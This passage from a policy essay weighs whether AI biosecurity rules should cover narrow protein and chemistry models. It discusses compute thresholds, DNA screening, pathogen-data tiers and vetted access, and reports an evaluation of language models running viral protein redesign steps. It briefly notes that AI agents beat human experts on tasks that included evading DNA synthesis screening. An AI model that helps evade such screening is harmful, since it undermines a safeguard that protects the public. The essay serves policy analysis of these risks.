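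Automation may eventually matter more than advice, because a novice who can send instructions to a robot needs less laboratory skill. GPT-5 has designed and run 36,000 experiments through the automated laboratory of Ginkgo Bioworks, an American biotechnology company. Experts told NTI that such laboratories could still automate only particular procedures, not the range of work that a human scientist does.

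## The arguments for and against covering narrow AI

In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues left narrow models to other laws because the harm was foreseeable, while the British government included some because nobody knew where the worst risks would arise. Later writers, most of whom wrote about biology, could also draw on ratings of individual tools, experiments with AI agents and a few draft laws.

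### Hazard, size and openness

The basic case for covering narrow AI is that it is odd for a rule meant to prevent mass casualties to cover a language model but leave out a protein model that could contribute to the same disaster. This argument does not depend on the danger already being here. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) reviewed the available studies in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* and concluded that neither language models nor biological tools posed an immediate risk. They still advised policymakers to concentrate on models developed for biology, including language models fine-tuned for it, instead of on all general-purpose models. Andrew Strait, one of the co-authors, had criticised the word "frontier" before the summit.

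Defenders of the narrower scope can also reply that breadth matters because nobody knows in advance what a new general-purpose model will be able to do. Its developer has to test it for many dangers, whereas the developer of a narrow tool knows what it is for. Researchers at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security see that knowledge as a reason to review narrow tools. According to mattsbiodefense's summary of their 2026 paper, a team that sets out to predict which mutations let a virus escape immunity knows its aim before it trains anything. It could therefore weigh the risks and benefits when it applies for funding, much earlier than anyone can usefully review a chatbot. This answers the argument from foreseeable harm well, but it supports a separate kind of review rather than the duties that apply to frontier developers.

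Rules based on model size miss most of these tools, which are far smaller than frontier language models. Researchers also do not seem to restrict access to the more worrying ones. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites an analysis that found no correlation between a tool's misuse-relevant capabilities and how easily people could obtain it.

Openness also weakens the case for covering narrow AI, since no law can recall copies people have already downloaded. A wider scope would mainly affect future models, but that may be enough to make it worthwhile because the field replaces its tools quickly.

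### Agents that use narrow tools

General-purpose AI could use narrow AI as a tool, and this has become one of the better arguments for looking at both. The Frontier Model Forum wants developers to evaluate them in combination. AI News (2026) reported that Google DeepMind, which makes both Gemini and AlphaFold, had acknowledged the issue of pairing general models with specialised biology models.

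*Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues, 2026) measured how well language models handle such a combination. The team, from the American biosecurity organisation SecureBio, divided the redesign of a viral protein into a planning task and eight steps, and gave 15 language models ten attempts each at every part. The models had to find the protein's structure, choose a design program, run it and pick the best results. Everything took place on a computer, and the team withheld the name of the virus and the property it wanted to change.

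Seven of the models, all from Anthropic or OpenAI, refused every task. Among the rest, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 did best. Both chose suitable tools every time, and both beat human specialists at planning the work and interpreting the results. But they were poor at deciding which parts of the protein to change. Gemini 3 Pro was the only model to complete every step at least once. Multiplying its success rates for the eight steps gives:

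1 × 1 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 1 × 0.5 × 1 × 0.6 ≈ 0.027

So it would complete the whole sequence in about 3 per cent of attempts, even when given the correct answers to earlier steps. These models are much less capable than the best of late 2026, so the figure is probably too low for current systems.

This could be seen as a reason to regulate the language model instead of the protein program, since the language model's developer can make it refuse. That approach works while the capable agents are closed. But two open-weight models, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.2, scored above the human average at running the design program, excluding attempts in which they stopped early. A user who can run such a model privately does not need a frontier company's permission, so the only remaining safeguards are those on the biological tool, the data behind it, or the materials the user has to buy.

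### The burden on research

Covering narrow AI would bring in a very different group of developers. Epoch AI lists more than a thousand biological models, whereas the US Commerce Department expected its 2024 draft reporting rule to affect at most 15 companies. Many biological models come from university groups with a few staff, no lawyers and no security team. If these groups each had to publish a safety framework and hire outside testers, some would give up useful medical work, and the public would gain nothing where the model was harmless.

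This is a decisive objection to applying frontier duties to every biological model, but hardly anyone has proposed that. In *AI and biosecurity*, a 2024 article in *Science*, Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues argued for mandatory evaluation of a small class of advanced models and warned that trying to control a large part of AI research would probably do more harm than good. They noted that scientists already accept formal review when they experiment on people or animals, or do the few kinds of biological research that could cause serious harm. They also argued against relying on voluntary promises, partly because academics are under pressure to publish quickly and lack training in biosecurity.

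The developers are also somewhat less scattered than their number suggests. Bloomfield and colleagues checked the author affiliations on 59 publications on biological models. Of these publications, 83 per cent had an author in the United States, Britain, China or Germany, and 58 per cent had one in the United States. Of the 20 models trained with the most compute, 18 had an author in the United States. A few governments could therefore regulate much of the field. But one of the two exceptions was presumably xTrimoPGLM-100B, the largest model, and having a co-author in the United States does not necessarily bring a model under American law.

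### Compute as a sign of danger

*Training Compute Thresholds* argues that a compute threshold for one scientific field makes sense only if compute is closely related to risk and the threshold does not cover too many developers. The paper says specialised biological tools probably meet neither condition, because data quality matters more for them than for general-purpose models and many groups can afford the necessary compute. It says a threshold might suit broader biological models such as ESM3.

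Later research has found that how biological models improve with size depends on the task. A protein language model assigns a probability to a sequence, and researchers use changes in that probability to estimate whether a mutation will help or damage the protein. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction*, explain why models get worse at this beyond a certain size. Larger models tend to assign higher probabilities to natural proteins. When the probability is extreme, a model scores nearly all mutations alike, so its scores no longer distinguish the important ones.

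Model size does help with generating proteins. *Scaling Unlocks Broader Generation and Deeper Functional Understanding of Proteins* reports laboratory tests of ProGen3, a family of models with up to 46 billion parameters. The larger models produced viable proteins from a much wider range of protein families. They also learned more from laboratory measurements, which improved their predictions about mutations.

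A compute threshold is therefore likely to cover the models that can generate the most varied proteins, but it could easily miss a small model that predicts mutations well. Several of the tools that the Global Risk Index rated Red make predictions of this kind, about how a virus might escape immunity. The ProGen3 results also suggest that size matters more once a developer has good experimental data, which is another reason to consider the data.

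Another problem with a threshold just for biology is that someone must decide which models are biological. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* points out that a developer can manipulate a definition based on the share of biological data by changing the data mix. All this is good evidence against relying on compute, but it does not show that narrow AI should stay out of scope. Lawmakers could refer to a model's purpose, data or tested abilities instead, though such a rule would be harder to apply.

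### Control over synthesis and laboratories

Others would control the step at which a design becomes a physical agent, rather than the software. Peppin and colleagues want risk assessments to cover the whole chain from intention to release, including materials, equipment and laboratory skill, because an improvement at one stage may make little difference if the others remain difficult. In the largest laboratory trial with novices, access to language models did not significantly increase the number who completed the core tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* found no published case by September 2026 of a new human pathogen designed by AI and shown to work in a laboratory.

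Screening DNA orders can also stop attackers who don't use AI, and Halstead estimated in 2024 that thousands of people could already create viruses from scratch without AI. According to mattsbiodefense, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI all signed the June 2026 letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory. They had an interest in supporting a safeguard whose burden falls mostly on another industry, but that does not make screening a bad safeguard.

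Bloomfield and colleagues support compulsory screening but say it is not enough, partly because attackers could join short strands of DNA. Screening is also least effective against the people design tools would help most. A state weapons programme can make its own DNA, and a scientist in a well-equipped laboratory may already have access to dangerous material.

AI may also make synthesis screening less reliable. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes a test in which every language-model agent outperformed the median human expert on computer tasks that included evading this screening. Screening software is improving too, and the Frontier Model Forum cites tests in which upgraded versions detected some AI-altered sequences.

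On this evidence, a government that could pass only one measure should choose compulsory screening, because it would reduce the risk from chatbots, design tools and attackers who don't use AI. The government would still have a reason to study narrow models, which is to learn which new tools might defeat the screening.

### Absorption by general-purpose models

General-purpose models may take over the work of specialised ones, which would make the question moot. Halstead expected developers to combine language models with biological tools in systems that would count as general-purpose under the EU's AI Act. If that happens across the field, existing laws will gradually cover more of the dangerous biological capabilities. A rule for narrow models could take years to agree and be obsolete soon after it took effect.

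So far, general-purpose models have mostly learned to operate specialised tools rather than replace them. These models are improving so quickly that this may change, and a law written now should allow for that possibility.

Even if general-purpose models absorbed all the abilities of narrow tools, the old tools would remain available, and an attacker might prefer a small program that runs privately and never refuses a request. The laws on frontier models also cover only the largest or most advanced systems, so smaller open models that later acquired the same biological abilities could fall outside those laws for the same reason that protein models do today.

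### Agreement on a wider scope

Each category added to an international text gives governments something else to dispute, and a vague one can make the whole text less useful. The word "narrow" is especially risky because it invites discussion of hiring tools and facial recognition, and a summit that discusses every harmful use of AI may make no progress on any of them.

The Bletchley Declaration is the only real test of this objection, and its clause on narrow AI did not prevent agreement. But the clause was vague and non-binding, and the governments hardly used it afterwards. Agreeing on specific, binding duties would have been harder.

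Bloomfield and colleagues see biology as one of the easier subjects for cooperation, since almost all governments have rejected biological weapons by joining the Biological Weapons Convention. They want countries to adopt similar rules so that developers cannot move to the most lenient country. If that proves slow, they want the countries with the most advanced AI to start effective evaluations anyway. This weakens the argument about dilution considerably, because national rules on a few biological models do not have to wait for a summit. Their proposal also suggests that diplomats should write "biological AI models" when they mean them, instead of "relevant specific narrow AI".

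### A trigger with two parts

Several proposals try to cover dangerous narrow models without burdening the rest. The 2024 article in *Science* would have a US federal agency evaluate certain biological models before release and impose safety measures if necessary, whether or not the developer received public funding. The proposal includes a presumption in favour of openness. Evaluators could avoid the most dangerous experiments by using substitutes, such as checking whether an automated system can make a harmless pathogen.

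A model would need evaluation if it met either of two conditions:

1. Its developer used very large computing resources, for example more than 10²⁶ operations, to train it on very large quantities of biological sequence or structure data.
2. Its developer used less compute but trained it on especially sensitive biological data that is not widely accessible. An example is new data linking a virus's genes to traits that could let it cause a pandemic.

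The protein model xTrimoPGLM-100B shows how the conditions work. Its training took about 6 × 10²³ operations, so:

(6 × 10²³) ÷ 10²⁶ = 0.006

That is 0.6 per cent of the threshold in the first condition. To reach it, a successor with a trillion parameters, ten times as many as xTrimoPGLM, would have to train on nearly 17 trillion amino acids. Epoch AI estimates that all known protein sequences contain about 1.4 trillion, so the model would have to train on them roughly 12 times. DNA data is more plentiful, but even Evo 2, with 40 billion parameters and about nine trillion DNA letters, took only around 2 × 10²⁴ operations to train, by the usual formula.

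So only the second condition could apply to xTrimoPGLM, and it probably does not. The model learned from unlabelled sequences, which do not record how easily a virus spreads or how ill it makes people. If someone trained it further on restricted measurements of those traits, the new version might qualify, depending on the lower compute threshold, which Bloomfield and colleagues did not specify. The threshold would have to be very low to cover fine-tuning, which they describe as often much cheaper than training a large model.

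The 10²⁶ threshold in Bloomfield and colleagues' first condition is a strange choice for a rule about biology. They took it from the Biden order, but the order set a threshold a thousand times lower, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The models most likely to meet the condition are very large general-purpose ones with large biological collections in their training data. A threshold of 10²³ would have covered xTrimoPGLM and the largest version of ESM3.

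The second condition is the valuable part of the proposal. It reflects the evidence that data matters more than compute, and it would apply to few developers. It is aimed at future models, since the proposal predicted that the models of 2024 would not show substantial risk in such tests. However, it probably leaves out existing tools that others have since rated as a high priority, such as EVEscape and ESM3, and it does not cover chemistry.

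### Regular reviews of the published evidence

Halstead's proposal, which the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) published in 2024, avoids having to set a threshold. Governments would first list the capabilities that could be dangerous and estimate the risk from each. They would then regularly search scientific papers for signs that released tools had those capabilities, and keep the results confidential to avoid helping attackers. Depending on what they found, officials could order further tests, issue voluntary guidance or write new rules. Halstead thought developers of especially risky tools might eventually need approval before publishing them. In the meantime, he wanted compulsory screening of DNA orders for all virus research, including privately funded work.

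Reviewing published papers is cheap, places no burden on harmless laboratories and requires no dangerous experiments. It is feasible, since the Global Risk Index did much the same a year later. But it would miss a company's unpublished model, and by the time it finds an open one, people may have downloaded it thousands of times. The Johns Hopkins researchers propose a review at the funding stage, which would help with open models from universities, so the two reviews would work well together.

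### The Senate framework

In April 2024 a group of US senators, including Mitt Romney and Jack Reed, proposed a licensing system for frontier models that explicitly covered some specialised models. Their *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024, reproduced by AGORA) would require developers to notify a federal body before training a frontier model and obtain a licence before releasing it. A low-risk model could be licensed for open release, while a riskier one might be available only to vetted customers.

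The definition of a frontier model had two requirements, and a model had to meet both:

- Its training took more than 10²⁶ operations.
- It was either general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development.

The first requirement cancels most of the effect of the second, which would otherwise seem to address dangerous narrow AI. No publicly known biological model would have needed a licence in 2024 or would need one now. If the senators had adopted the Biden order's lower threshold for biology as well as its general one, the framework would have covered at least two of these models.

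The senators may have wanted to prepare for much larger specialised models. They may also have wanted to reassure small developers, in which case the high threshold did what they intended.

Romney, Reed and three colleagues turned the framework into a bill that December, as MeriTalk reported. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) kept the joint test but changed the specialised category to models "designed to produce outputs" about biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber capabilities. That wording would include a model of crop genomes, though again only above 10²⁶ operations. The Secretary of Commerce would have had to suggest any changes to the definition at least every two years, based on what models could do, so the threshold might eventually have come down. AIP's bill tracker entry, *Preserving American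 Dominance in AI Act*, lists no action after the bill's introduction, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later.

### Limits on pathogen data

Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, would restrict the most dangerous training data before it reaches any developer. They sort biological data into five levels:

| Level | What the data could teach a model |
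|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which includes the vast majority of biological data |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells |
| 2 | Traits such as host range and survival in the environment, for viruses that could cause pandemics in animals |
| 3 | Transmissibility, virulence, immune evasion and resistance to treatment, for viruses likely to infect humans |
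| 4 | How to enhance transmissibility, virulence or immune evasion in potential pandemic viruses beyond known natural strains |

Level 0 data would have no restrictions. At the higher levels, approved scientists would increasingly work inside secure computer systems, where they bring their programs to the data and take away only checked results. A model trained there on the most hazardous data would also have to stay inside. The controls would apply to newly created data, since nobody can withdraw what is already public.

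There is some evidence that this would work. ESM3, like Evo 2, performed worse on viruses after its developers left viral data out of training. When researchers later fine-tuned Evo 2 on sequences from 110 harmful viruses that infect humans, it improved and gained what *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* calls a "modest" ability to identify variants of the COVID-19 virus that evade immunity. So training data affects what these models can do, but leaving it out achieves little if others can easily find it.

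The scheme rests on the assumption that models need laboratory measurements to learn the most dangerous traits. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If large models can predict the other dangerous traits from public sequences, the levels would need revision and the controls would achieve much less. Health officials also need to share data quickly in an epidemic, which is when measurements of a dangerous virus are most useful. The proposal would lift restrictions for pathogens that cause a significant outbreak, but someone would have to make that decision within days.

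Unlike most rules for models, data controls affect the laboratories that produce a few sensitive datasets and leave the hundreds of groups that write software free to publish. If dangerous data were hard to obtain, governments would also have less reason to worry about open biological models. Data controls are therefore one of the more promising ways to deal with narrow AI, provided that the assumption about measurements holds.

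### Access for vetted users

Developers could also restrict the riskiest tools to vetted users, as NTI's 2026 framework for managed access proposes. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, describes a similar option in which the government would identify the riskiest tools, require assessments of them, and could limit unrestricted access to researchers with relevant expertise. The paper also suggests preparing society for capable tools to be widely available, in case restrictions fail or cost too much.

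Restricting access preserves most of the scientific benefit, because fairly few people have a legitimate use for a tool that predicts viral escape. Frontier companies have begun to do something similar with general-purpose models, and OpenAI announced a trusted-access programme for biodefence in June 2026. But identity checks do not stop a qualified insider, and restricting a tool does little to prevent misuse if an equally good one is free to download. Vetting therefore suits new tools that are clearly better than the open alternatives.

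The proposals would treat the three test systems as follows:

| | GPT-4-class language model | xTrimoPGLM-100B | Small chemistry model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-part trigger, 2024 | No | Only if its developer added sensitive data | No |
| GovAI reviews, 2024 | No, they concern biological tools | Yes, as a subject of review | Probably not |
| Senate framework, 2024 | No, below 10²⁶ | No, below 10²⁶ | No, below 10²⁶ |
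| Limits on pathogen data, 2026 | Only if its developer wanted restricted data | Only if its developer wanted restricted data | No |
| Vetted access, 2026 | No, it concerns biological tools | Depends on its risk level | Probably not |

The chemistry model is a poor test case for these proposals because nearly all of them are about pathogens. That priority is defensible, since a chemical cannot spread from person to person. But it means that few if any of the proposals would cover the system behind the best-known demonstration of dangerous narrow AI.

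### Cyber and other domains

The Senate texts named cyber and nuclear work alongside biology and chemistry. Cyber seems more likely than nuclear work to have dangerous narrow AI too. Specialised programs have searched software for flaws for many years, and a model that could only break into computers would still be hazardous.

In 2026, however, the strongest systems for cyberattacks are general-purpose. mattsbiodefense calls Claude Mythos a "frontier cybersecurity model" and relays reports that Anthropic, its developer, sent about six engineers to help the NSA use it. An earlier version, Claude Mythos Preview, also designed working protein binders, which a narrow cyber model could not do.

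The two fields differ for good reasons. Software is written in text, and language models already learn from huge amounts of it. An attack requires general skills: reading documentation, making plans and writing programs. A computer can also check within seconds whether an attack on a test system worked, so developers can train a model on millions of attempts. Protein sequences follow different patterns from ordinary text, and a laboratory may need weeks to find out whether a design works.

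For now, rules about general-purpose models cover the most dangerous cyber systems without any clause on narrow AI. The June 2026 executive order could also cover a narrow system if one became strong enough. The rules are more likely to miss a smaller general-purpose model that someone has fine-tuned for hacking, and a clause on narrow AI would not cover that model either.

The case for covering narrow AI because of nuclear risks is weaker. The hardest part of making a nuclear weapon is obtaining enriched uranium or plutonium, which governments guard closely, and the senators gave no example of a specialised model that would help. Autonomous weapons are often narrow AI, but their makers intend them to be dangerous, and governments negotiate about them as weapons. Biology and chemistry remain the only fields with a concrete example of a specialised model that was built for a good purpose but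 could be used to cause mass casualties.
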